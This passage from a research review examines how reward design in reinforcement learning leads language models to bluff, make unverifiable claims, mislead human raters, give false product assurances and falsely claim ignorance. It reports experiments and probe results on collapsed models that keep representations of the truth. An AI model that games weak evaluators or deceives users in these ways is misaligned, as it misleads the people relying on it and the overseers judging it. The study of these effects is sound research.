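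The puzzles need proofs two or three levels deep. For each depth, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice, once from its ordinary starting point and once after a preliminary phase they call sharpening, which rewarded only valid certificates and so raised *p*. Two of the other three conditions use code models, and the third uses a set of arithmetic problems where the unchecked answer is "I don't know".

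Honesty here is the share of buggy programs, or of underivable conclusions, that the model labels correctly when it gives its most likely answer. In the arithmetic condition, it is the share of problems the model answers. A run counts as collapsed if its honesty at the last evaluation is at most 20%, and as surviving if it is at least 60%. The table gives the nearest values of *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed or survived, with *p* measured before the main training.

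| Task and model | *p* | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same after sharpening | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-level logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same after sharpening | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
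| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse. This is a good result for the simple threshold because it needs no fitted constants, but many of the ranges are wide and most of their endpoints come from a single run.

On code, too, models that avoided collapse still became much less honest. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% at step 30 and recovered only to 39% by the end of training at step 100. For Phi-3.5-mini, the share fell from 65% to 7%, then reached 49% after 200 steps. A developer who stopped the first run at step 30 would have had a model that called every buggy program correct, even though the rewards were on the right side of the threshold.

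At 0.95 the Qwen coder reached 0% by step 20 and stayed there. This is a very simple form of substitution, since the model replaced checkable verdicts with unchecked ones on the same programs, and all of the new verdicts are false.

### Runs near the threshold and a random payment

Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control on the logic puzzles to test whether checking the certificates has an effect beyond that of the average reward. On underivable puzzles, the control gives the answer "underivable" a reward of *r* with probability equal to the model's starting *p*, whether or not the certificate is valid. The expected reward is initially the same as when certificates are checked, but a model that gets better at writing certificates receives no extra reward.

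The table shows final honesty for the runs nearest the threshold. Each number comes from one run, and runs with the same reward settings differ only in their seed, which sets the order of the training data.

| Puzzle | *pr*/*b* | Steps | Checked certificates | Random payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.80 | 100 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Two-level | 0.93 | 100 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| Two-level | 0.95 | 160 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
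| Two-level | 1.07 | 100 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| Three-level | 0.92 | 160 | 20%, 47%, 36% | Three runs, all at 0–0.2% |

At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four checked runs recovered, including one that had fallen to 6% at step 80. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to at least 0.86, which brought the current ratio to about 1.06. In the training samples, better certificates accounted for about 11 percentage points of a 12-point gain in success rate, and attempting easier puzzles accounted for the rest. When rewards were random, training did not favor a higher success rate, and every run that began below the threshold collapsed.

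Chance strongly affects the outcome in this narrow band. The two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps. By step 40, the run that later recovered was the less honest of the two, at 40% against 67%. A simulation of the race, built without using these runs, gave a run at 0.93 a 15% to 59% chance of surviving 100 steps, depending on how the optimiser was modelled.

They also recorded a forecast for the runs on three-level puzzles at 0.92 before those runs finished. They gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that every run with random payments would collapse. No checked run survived, and all three with random payments collapsed. A correct forecast is better evidence than a fit made afterwards, although three runs are too few to distinguish a 4% chance from a 13% one.

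### Paying too much for bugs

Because of the coupling, too high a reward for counterexamples would do harm, since the push toward "buggy" on buggy programs also carries over to correct ones. The simple comparison leaves out this effect, so it implies that a higher reward can only help. Based on the couplings measured in both code models, the harm would outweigh the benefit above a ratio of about 2.2.

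| Model and *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | All programs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen coder at 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Qwen coder at 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini before training | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| Phi-3.5-mini at 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-mini at 3 | 87% | 52% | 70% |

The last column is the average of the other two because the held-out set has equal numbers of buggy and correct programs. At a ratio of 3, both models look far more honest about buggy programs but wrongly call about half of the correct ones buggy. Overall, the Qwen coder is less accurate than before training, and Phi-3.5-mini is no more accurate. When the researchers trained the Qwen coder on buggy programs alone, it was calling every correct program buggy within 30 steps.

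A similar side effect appears in larger models that learn to repair code. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (*PreciseCoder*, 2026) trained models on buggy programs with a reward that depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests. They also asked the models to fix programs that were already correct. The share that the models left alone fell from 31% to 19% at 4 billion parameters, from 37% to 31% at 9 billion and from 31% to 27% at 27 billion. The needless edits were often harmless, and the share of correct programs that the models broke also fell at all three sizes.

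Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a weaker parallel. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical statements, and the share of true statements that it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. But the reported rates imply that, out of 200 true statements, the original model called 42 true and 77 false, and gave no readable verdict on the other 81. After training, it called 97 true and 103 false. Among the statements on which it gave a verdict, the share wrongly called false therefore fell from 65% to 52%.

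Penalizing a judge for approving bad code involves a similar trade-off. Deng and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever their judge accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 77% to 63%.

### Generous payments followed by a cut

Because of this race, a developer may be able to train with smaller rewards. The developer can start with a large reward for certificates, then reduce it once the model is good at producing them. By then the model succeeds more often, and training pushes it less toward the other class.

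Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps. In runs that began at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. When they gave rewards at random in the first 100 steps instead, honesty dropped to 29% after the cut and then returned to 83%. Rewarding valid certificates in those steps therefore prevented a large drop in honesty but wasn't necessary for recovery.

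The difference was larger on the three-level puzzles. After sharpening, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended between 78% and 82%. The same rewards had left the unsharpened model between 20% and 47% honest. All three runs started from the same sharpened model. It had already received 200 extra training steps, so some of its advantage could come from that training rather than from the order of the rewards.

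### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every conclusion derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable conclusions from underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the two-level model's internal activity before the main training, when it could separate the two with 99% accuracy. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten collapsed models.

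Given one conclusion of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The collapsed models had kept the distinction even though their answers no longer reflected it, which is why the researchers call the false answers bluffs. The result doesn't establish that a model consults this information and decides to contradict it, since a probe can read information that plays no part in the answer.

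Someone monitoring the model with the probe's original cutoff would also have missed most of the false answers. The probe's scores for underivable conclusions had drifted toward those for derivable ones, so it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable ones as derivable. The two groups' scores still differed, but the monitor would have needed some puzzles with known answers to see this.

### When the unchecked answer is "I don't know"

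In the arithmetic condition, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*λ*. Adding *λ* to every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged and puts the problem in the same form as the code task. "I don't know" then earns *λ* for certain, a right answer earns 1 + *λ* and a wrong one earns 0. The model is initially right 70.1% of the time when it answers, so "I don't know" has the higher expected reward when *λ* is above 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

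With penalties below the threshold, the model declined at most 3% of held-out problems. At four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose above the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile at that penalty. This is the same race with a different bad outcome, in which the collapsed model states no false sums but falsely claims not to know how to do problems it could solve.

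Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, independently found the same kind of collapse when a safe fallback earned a fixed reward. In their maze task, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, *c* for retreating to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. At *c* = 0.1, the small network ignored the safe square. At *c* = 0.2, it learned a useful mixture of seeking the goal and retreating but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards it always retreated. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model learned to decline every mathematics problem in its training set at *c* = 0.4, and a 4-billion-parameter model neither finished a game of Minesweeper nor hit a mine at *c* = 0.5.

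Arora and colleagues observed that useful behaviour could develop when *c* was below the success rate, which agrees with the threshold if *r* = 1 and *b* = *c*. They attribute the collapse to the learning signal, which shrinks as one outcome becomes nearly certain. The two accounts are compatible, since the rewards determine which answer training favours at first, and the shrinking signal explains why a model that has almost stopped making attempts seldom resumes. But the researchers found their boundary by trying different rewards rather than predicting it from a starting success rate, so they did not replicate the threshold.

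### From two verdicts to factual prose

The evaluator in the code task never catches a bluff, because the task has a built-in reward for uncheckable answers. Real evaluators reject some claims that they can't check. If an evaluator accepts uncheckable claims with probability *a*, and rejected claims earn nothing, the expected reward is *pr* for the checkable answer and *ab* for the uncheckable one. In the earlier illustration, the evaluator accepted 82% of familiar claims and 95% of obscure ones, so the reward for an accepted familiar claim would have to be about 1.16 times the reward for an accepted obscure one to remove the incentive to make obscure claims. To set rewards this way, the evaluator would have to know which claims it had really been able to check. The verdict alone shows this in the code task, but a rater who reads a biography may not realise that she has missed an error.

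A premium could also go too far in prose, as it did for correct programs, by leading the model to pad its answers with claims that can be confirmed, like the immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes.

A model writing prose has many more options than one choosing between two verdicts. It can leave a claim out, make it vaguer or write about something else. An obscure claim may also be true, whereas "correct" is always false for a buggy program. Spillover may also be weaker in prose. The models in these experiments begin every answer with the verdict, so they make the same choice between two words for every program, and the measured couplings are close to 1. A model writing about a composer's birthplace and her influence makes no such shared choice.

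The main experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters and runs of no more than 200 steps. A more capable model would have a higher *p* on the same programs, which makes bluffing less attractive, but a developer would probably train it on harder ones. Deng and colleagues give some indication of what happens at a larger size, using a judge with 35 billion parameters that can run tests before it decides. In a trial run they rewarded only agreement with the official verdict, on a training set in which 85% of programs were faulty. The reward rose, but the model's tool use fell from 4.9 calls per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Both verdicts were checked in this case, so the model could not earn rewards for unchecked claims, but it could guess the more common verdict without looking for evidence. In the final version, the researchers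 gave a reward of 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 for an input that broke it. Training then raised the share of faulty programs for which the model found a working counterexample from 41% to 63%.

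## Experiments on what human and simulated raters accept

In the code task, a program could confirm every working counterexample. People and the reward models that imitate them are less reliable checkers, so training might also make a model's errors harder for them to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a shopping assistant trained to please its customers. Pang and colleagues had people look for errors in descriptions of images.

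| Study | Source of the training reward | What it had to go on | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | A reward model | The question and the model's argument, without the story | 35 people with the story and three minutes |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple tests | The program's output on two inputs | 10 students with ten minutes, who could run tests |
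| Liang and colleagues | Choices of a simulated customer | The conversation and sometimes the prices | Language models |
| Pang and colleagues | Reference answers | The right answer to every question | 10 people with the image |

These studies show several ways raters can come to accept errors. They don't measure drift directly, because none of them sorted a model's claims by whether the training evaluator could tell if they were true.

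### Three minutes to judge an answer about a story

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they already had the right answers. In the reading task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picks one of two possible answers to a question, and argues for it. In the programming task, it writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

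The researchers trained two models of 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about passages like those in the task. The other was more general and learnt from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters tested programs. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs, so the reward was 1 for a program that passed the two simplest tests and 0 for any other. This reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63), and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

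People judged the models only after training. The readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one. The programmers were students who could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of a model had produced an answer. The detection rates in the table cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

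| Task and reward | Answers that raters approved | Wrong judgements by raters | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved more of their answers afterward. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The detection rates are slightly inflated because a rater who was exactly 50% confident in a wrong answer counts as having caught it.

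Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes on the trained model's output, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible raters. It wasn't due to less effort either, since readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

### Better persuasion or harder errors

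On the reading task, raters caught fewer wrong answers after training because the model argued for them more persuasively. The errors that remained after training can't explain the drop. Each question had only two options, so when the model was wrong both before and after training, it had picked the same wrong answer and only its argument had changed. After training, the arguments contradicted themselves less often, and raters found the evidence in them more convincing, even when the model had invented it.

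Substitution may still have occurred among the arguments' supporting claims. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words, so a rater would have to read 1,250 words a minute to finish it once in three minutes. Many supporting claims were therefore uncheckable for these raters, though someone with more time could have checked them. An increase in such claims after training would be substitution, but Wen and colleagues did not count them.

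The programming results are easier to reconcile with residual errors. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas the trained model produced wrong programs that passed all the rater's tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so it would tend to remove the faults that such tests reveal and leave the others. Comparing only problems that both models got wrong doesn't rule this out, because a program can lose its obvious faults and still be wrong.

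In one example, though, the program became worse. The starting model's version passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's version only 26.8%, yet the trained version passed every test that the raters wrote. It no longer had an error that raters could find, but it had more errors that they couldn't. The example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern was. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the raters depended more on their tests.

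Wen and colleagues also trained models using the correct answers as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison suggests that the weak evaluator was the cause.

### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the reading experiment's code and found a serious problem. Neither reward model received the story during reinforcement learning. Each received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check the argument against the story.

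The model in training also saw little of each story, because the code cut the text after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the training examples as not containing enough. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learnt to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

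They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. This required Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that could take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern was fragile even without the full story.

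In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original researchers said that they had limited the reward model's knowledge by design, because real raters with little time can't check a long article either. They added that common training software shortens texts in the same way and that they had never rewarded deception as such. The argument about raters is reasonable for the reward model, although the critics point out that judges in the earlier research that the experiment imitated had extra help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The argument is weaker as a defence of cutting the model's own copy, because a rater's lack of time doesn't justify asking the model about a story it hasn't been given in full.

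The critique is incomplete too. It repaired only the set-up with the general reward model and repeated no part of the human study. A model with 72% accuracy still makes errors, and nobody knows whether people would find them easier or harder to detect. The critique also changed what the model knew and what the evaluator knew at the same time, so its runs don't show how much of the improvement came from the better-informed evaluator.

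The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

The missing story also limits what the experiment can show about drift. Without the story, the reward model couldn't check any claim about it, before or after training, so the model being trained had no checkable claims to abandon. The experiment is still useful evidence that when an evaluator can't check anything, the reward no longer depends on accuracy and the model learns to be convincing instead.

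### A shopping assistant and its simulated customer

*Machine Bullshit* takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In the main experiment, an assistant has a table listing the features of three products. The customer doesn't see the table and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the entry for that feature to present, absent or unspecified, and recorded what the assistant said about it. They ran 1,200 conversations for each of the three settings.

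*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the earlier project that the assistants came from. In place of human raters, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It compared two conversations and chose the one with better service, before finding out whether the product met its needs. The researchers collected 10,000 such choices for training. The choices were ratings of satisfaction, not strictly of truth, but a customer who believes an assurance will usually be more satisfied by it.

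The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter assistant made each claim before and after training.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Says the feature is present | Says it doesn't know | Says the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

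After training, the assistant gave mostly the same answer whatever its table contained, and it almost stopped admitting ignorance. An assurance about an unspecified feature could turn out to be true, but it is called false here because the assistant had no grounds for it. A 7-billion-parameter assistant changed in much the same way.

*RLHS* measured how customers fared with a 7-billion-parameter shopping assistant. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. This resembles Lang and colleagues' result, in which the rater saw only part of what the system did. The trained models also did worse than before on *TruthfulQA*,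 although none of their training concerned popular misconceptions.

The assistant still seemed to represent the facts after training. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers and compared them with what it told the customer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. It rose by 0.285 after training, and they conclude that the assistant became less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than more confused about it. The index doesn't show why the correlation weakened, because a model that gave the same positive answer every time would also score close to 1. The collapsed logic models in the previous section were similar in that a probe could still tell their true answers from their false ones.

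### Whether the unknown case grew more

Liang and colleagues also claim that training increased false assurances more when the assistant had no information about whether the feature was present than when it had information that the feature was absent. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the increase.

| Growth in false assurances | Feature unknown | Feature known to be absent |
|---|---|---|
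| 8-billion model, percentage points | 63.6 | 56.1 |
| 8-billion model, factor by which the odds rose | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| 8-billion model, factor by which the rate rose | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 7-billion model, percentage points | 56.8 | 52.1 |
| 7-billion model, factor by which the odds rose | 13.2 | 10.5 |
| 7-billion model, factor by which the rate rose | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The unknown case grew more in percentage points and in odds, but the known-absent case grew more as a ratio of rates. The ratio isn't a fair comparison because a rate of 20.9% can rise to at most 4.8 times its starting value, while a rate of 11.8% can rise to 8.5 times. Odds have no upper limit, and they are the natural measure here because training on a reward with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that depends on its advantage in reward.

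However, the evidence for a difference in odds is weaker than the paper's test suggests. The paper reports a test statistic of 15.34, a value so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in 10,000 times. Recalculating the statistic from the published percentages, with 1,200 conversations in each condition, gives about 3.1, which chance would exceed about 8% of the time. The researchers ran their evaluation five times and may have counted each conversation five times, which would give about 15. But repeated runs on the same conversations are not independent evidence. The smaller model's results point in the same direction, so a modest difference is plausible.

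Even a large difference would be weak evidence of drift. The simulated customer couldn't see the features in either case, so it couldn't check an assurance whether the assistant's table had a blank or a "no". Only the assistant's own information differed, and it may have been easier for the model to fill in a blank than to contradict an entry.

*RLHS* varied whether the customer could see the prices, so the same set-up could properly test for drift. Researchers could train one assistant with customers who see prices and another with customers who don't, then count each assistant's false statements about price and about features. If the assistants drift, their false statements will be concentrated on whatever their customers couldn't see.

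### Unsupported claims and weasel words

Liang and colleagues also had a language model, o3-mini, label whole answers for four kinds of misleading language. Two are close to the uncheckable claims discussed here. An "unverified claim" asserts something without evidence or credible support, and "weasel words" are vague expressions, such as "many experts say", that commit the speaker to very little.

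On the shopping task, unverified claims rose by 55.6% after training and weasel words by 26.8%, apparently in percentage points. On a broader set of 2,400 conversations with assistants in 100 roles, the increases were 9.4% and 9.9%. The large effect was therefore mostly limited to the situation in which the assistant trained.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants an OLED television, but the assistant's table doesn't specify the panel type of two of the three sets. Before training, the assistant told the customer this information was missing. After training, it said that these two sets "could potentially deliver" a superior picture with deeper blacks. This vague wording can reassure the customer by suggesting an OLED panel without claiming one, and the customer could hardly prove it wrong.

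Such examples resemble substitution, but the counts don't establish it. Each label records whether an answer contains a certain kind of language, so a longer answer has more chances to receive the label. The study also did not count how many checkable claims disappeared. A claim may also be easy to check elsewhere even if the answer gives no evidence for it.

Liang and colleagues found that weasel words did customers little harm. They estimated how much each of four kinds of language lowered a customer's score when the other three stayed the same. Weasel words lowered it by 0.15 before training and by an amount indistinguishable from zero afterwards. Unverified claims lowered it by 0.58 before and 0.53 after. The most harmful kind after training was paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, for instance by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its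 risks. It lowered the score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. An evaluator who checked each claim for truth would still accept these statements.

On political prompts, the trained 8-billion-parameter assistant's use of weasel words rose by 9.8% and its unverified claims by 4.2%. Liang and colleagues also looked at five widely used models, but without a before-and-after comparison. Weasel words were the most common of the four kinds of language in all five. On questions of political opinion, the share of answers containing them ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o mini. These figures can't establish that training pushed the five models toward claims nobody can refute, and cautious wording may be the right response to a contested question.

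The labels are uncertain. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, human annotators hardly agreed on which answers should receive them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18. The language model matched the majority of annotators 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of them agreed. But a majority can be narrow, and with this much disagreement between individuals, it is unclear what a nine-point rise in "unverified claims" means. The results on false assurances are much more reliable because they compare what the assistant said with a table of facts.

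### Fewer errors that are harder to find

Pang and colleagues trained their image models with an accurate evaluator. People had reviewed a reference answer for each question, and a language model judged whether differently worded answers had the same meaning as the reference. This evaluator could catch errors that people usually miss, so training did not reward the models for making them. Even so, people found the models' errors harder to detect after training.

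The researchers first had 65 volunteers judge claims about images. Five people judged each claim, with at most 20 seconds to do so. An error was "obvious" if at least four of the five judged it correctly. It was "elusive" if at most two did, or if three did but the typical response took more than 12 seconds. For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of participants rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden. The dataset has 1,114 questions about obvious errors, 715 about elusive ones and 899 with no error.

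Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. The 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model's accuracy rose from 53.38% to 80.63% on the obvious questions and from 32.72% to 56.82% on the elusive ones. Ten people then looked for errors in image descriptions the model wrote before and after training. They detected 70% of the false sentences from the starting model and 60% of those from the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on each sentence from the trained model (13.15 seconds, compared with 12.39).

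The accuracies may explain this. Suppose the model answered all 1,829 questions about errors, and that each wrong answer produces an error of the same type as its question, obvious or elusive. Suppose also that people detect 90% of obvious errors and 30% of elusive ones, before and after training. These rates are invented, but they fit the researchers' definitions of the categories.

| | Before training | After accuracy-only training |
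|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 519 | 216 |
| Elusive errors | 481 | 309 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 525 |
| Elusive share of errors | 48% | 59% |
| Expected detection rate | 61% | 55% |

Training removed 58% of the obvious errors but only 36% of the elusive ones. The elusive share of errors rose because the model improved faster on the easier questions. The number of elusive errors fell by 172, and no individual error became harder to detect in this calculation, so this drift did not involve substitution. Accuracy-only training had the same uneven effect on both of the other models in the study.

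This accounts for a fall of about six percentage points, compared with ten in the human study. The shift between categories could explain all ten only if people detected almost every obvious error and almost no elusive ones. But each category also contains easier and harder errors. If training also removed the easier ones first within each category, residual errors alone could account for the rest of the fall.

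People can miss fewer errors even when they detect a smaller share of them, if the model makes fewer errors. If they missed 30% of 1,000 errors before training and 40% of 525 afterwards, the number missed would fall from 300 to 210. This calculation is only illustrative, since it applies detection rates from the descriptions to errors on the questions.

This result matters for interpreting other studies because the evaluator was accurate. Details that people find hard to verify in an image may also be hard for a model to get right, so the detection rate can fall even when the evaluator has no weakness for the model to exploit. This is another reason to do comparison runs with a better-informed evaluator.

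### A heavier penalty for errors people miss

Pang and colleagues call their method with the heavier penalty DAPO-V. For questions with human judgements, the reward is

*R* = *C* − *k*(1 − *a*)(1 − *C*),

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *a* is the share of people who judged the claim correctly, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. A right answer always earns 1. With *k* = 0.5, a wrong answer earns −0.1 if 80% of people judged the claim correctly and −0.4 if only 20% did.

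The penalty gives elusive errors more weight in training. It doesn't make the model prefer one kind of question to another, because the algorithm compares answers to the same question. If half of the answers in a group are right, their advantages are +0.55 and −0.55 at *a* = 0.8, and +0.70 and −0.70 at *a* = 0.2. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which would turn both pairs into +1 and −1 and cancel the extra weight, so the researchers left this step out.

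They also let *k* change during training. They set a limit on the model's average error, weighted by how hard each claim was for people to judge. *k* rises when the error is above the limit and falls when it is below.

For LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy on the elusive questions reached 65.13%, about eight points more than with accuracy-only training, and accuracy on the obvious ones rose slightly to 81.98%. Removing only the extra penalty lowered accuracy on the elusive questions to 55.88%, so most of the gain came from the penalty. Versions of the reward also improved results by four to five points with two other training algorithms. The method needs a reference answer for each question and several people to judge the claim, which limits its use.

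In the human study, people detected 77.2% of the false sentences from this model, compared with 60% after accuracy-only training and 70% before any training. The accuracies don't predict a rise above the starting level. On the assumptions used above, the model would make 201 obvious errors and 249 elusive ones. That elusive share, 55%, is lower than after accuracy-only training but higher than before training, so people should have detected about 57% of its errors, fewer than the 61% predicted for the starting model. The heavier penalty may have removed the errors that were hardest to detect within each category. The descriptions may also have contained different kinds of errors from the questions.

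The descriptions were unusual because the researchers, to obtain enough errors, told the models to describe each image boldly and to make specific guesses about blurry or ambiguous details. These instructions invite claims that are hard to check. The participants did not know which model had written a sentence, but they saw only about ten true sentences for every 100 false ones. Someone who called every sentence false would have had a perfect detection rate, and the reported rates do not include how often people rejected true sentences.

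The study was also small, with 100 false sentences per model. Assuming each of the ten participants judged every sentence, the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 4 percentage points if their judgements were independent, and as much as 13 if they always agreed. With a 13-point margin, chance could explain the difference between the starting model and either trained model, but would be unlikely to explain the 17-point difference between the two trained models.

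## Automated fact-checkers as the source of reward

An automated fact-checker can search for evidence on every claim in an answer, so it should catch obscure errors that a hurried rater would miss. But it scores only the claims it first extracts from the text, so a model might get a higher reward by writing sentences from which the checker extracts no claims.

### From an answer to a score

Most of these programs use claim decomposition, which means splitting an answer into single factual claims and checking each one. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe the program that Chen and colleagues later adapted for their reward. It works in five steps:

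1. **Extraction.** A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with a few neighbouring sentences for context. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
2. **Filtering.** The same model keeps only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. It leaves out advice, fiction and opinions.
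3. **Retrieval.** The program enters each claim into Google and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results.
4. **Verdict.** A language model decides whether the results support every part of the claim.
5. **Combination.** The program turns the number of supported claims, *S*, and the number of extracted claims, *T*, into a score.

The simplest score is precision, *S*/*T*, but an answer with a single safe claim has perfect precision. VeriScore therefore also calculates recall, which is *S*/*K* capped at 1, where *K* is the median number of claims in models' answers of that kind. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Only Say What You Know* still used it as the main measure in 2026, with GPT-5 as the language model.

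In the invented answer about Ilse Varnhorn, the filter would probably keep the claims about Bremen, the premiere and the canon. If the search found only the encyclopedia entry, precision would be one third. The program would probably not score the sentences about later composers, performances by 2040 and the comparison of three accounts, although any of them could be false.

This combines two of the scoring rules discussed earlier. The checker counts an obscure fact as unsupported if the search finds nothing, but leaves a vague statement out of the score, so the model can still drift toward vagueness.

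### Vague, subjective and unsupported statements

VeriScore followed two other checkers. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the percentage that Wikipedia supports. They chose biographies for their specific, objective statements and warned that the method doesn't suit nuanced or debatable ones.

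SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended this approach to other subjects. SAFE originally used GPT-3.5 and Google Search, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests. Song and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, write that SAFE adds two steps after extraction, replacing unclear references such as pronouns and deciding whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

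| Statement | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, such as "All My Sons has key themes" | Extracts it and looks for support | Extracts it, but the relevance check may remove it | Is meant to leave it out |
| Opinion | Extracts it, usually as not supported | Extracts it, but the relevance check may remove it | Is meant to leave it out |
| Specific, but the search finds nothing | Not supported | Not supported | Unsupported |
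| True, but beside the question | Lowers the score in the human version | Is meant to leave it out | Supported |

The last row matters for training because a true statement about the wrong subject raises the score with both automated scorers. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators could label a fact irrelevant, and the published percentages imply that such facts stayed in the total and lowered the score. Their automated version checks only whether a fact is supported, and VeriScore doesn't check relevance either.

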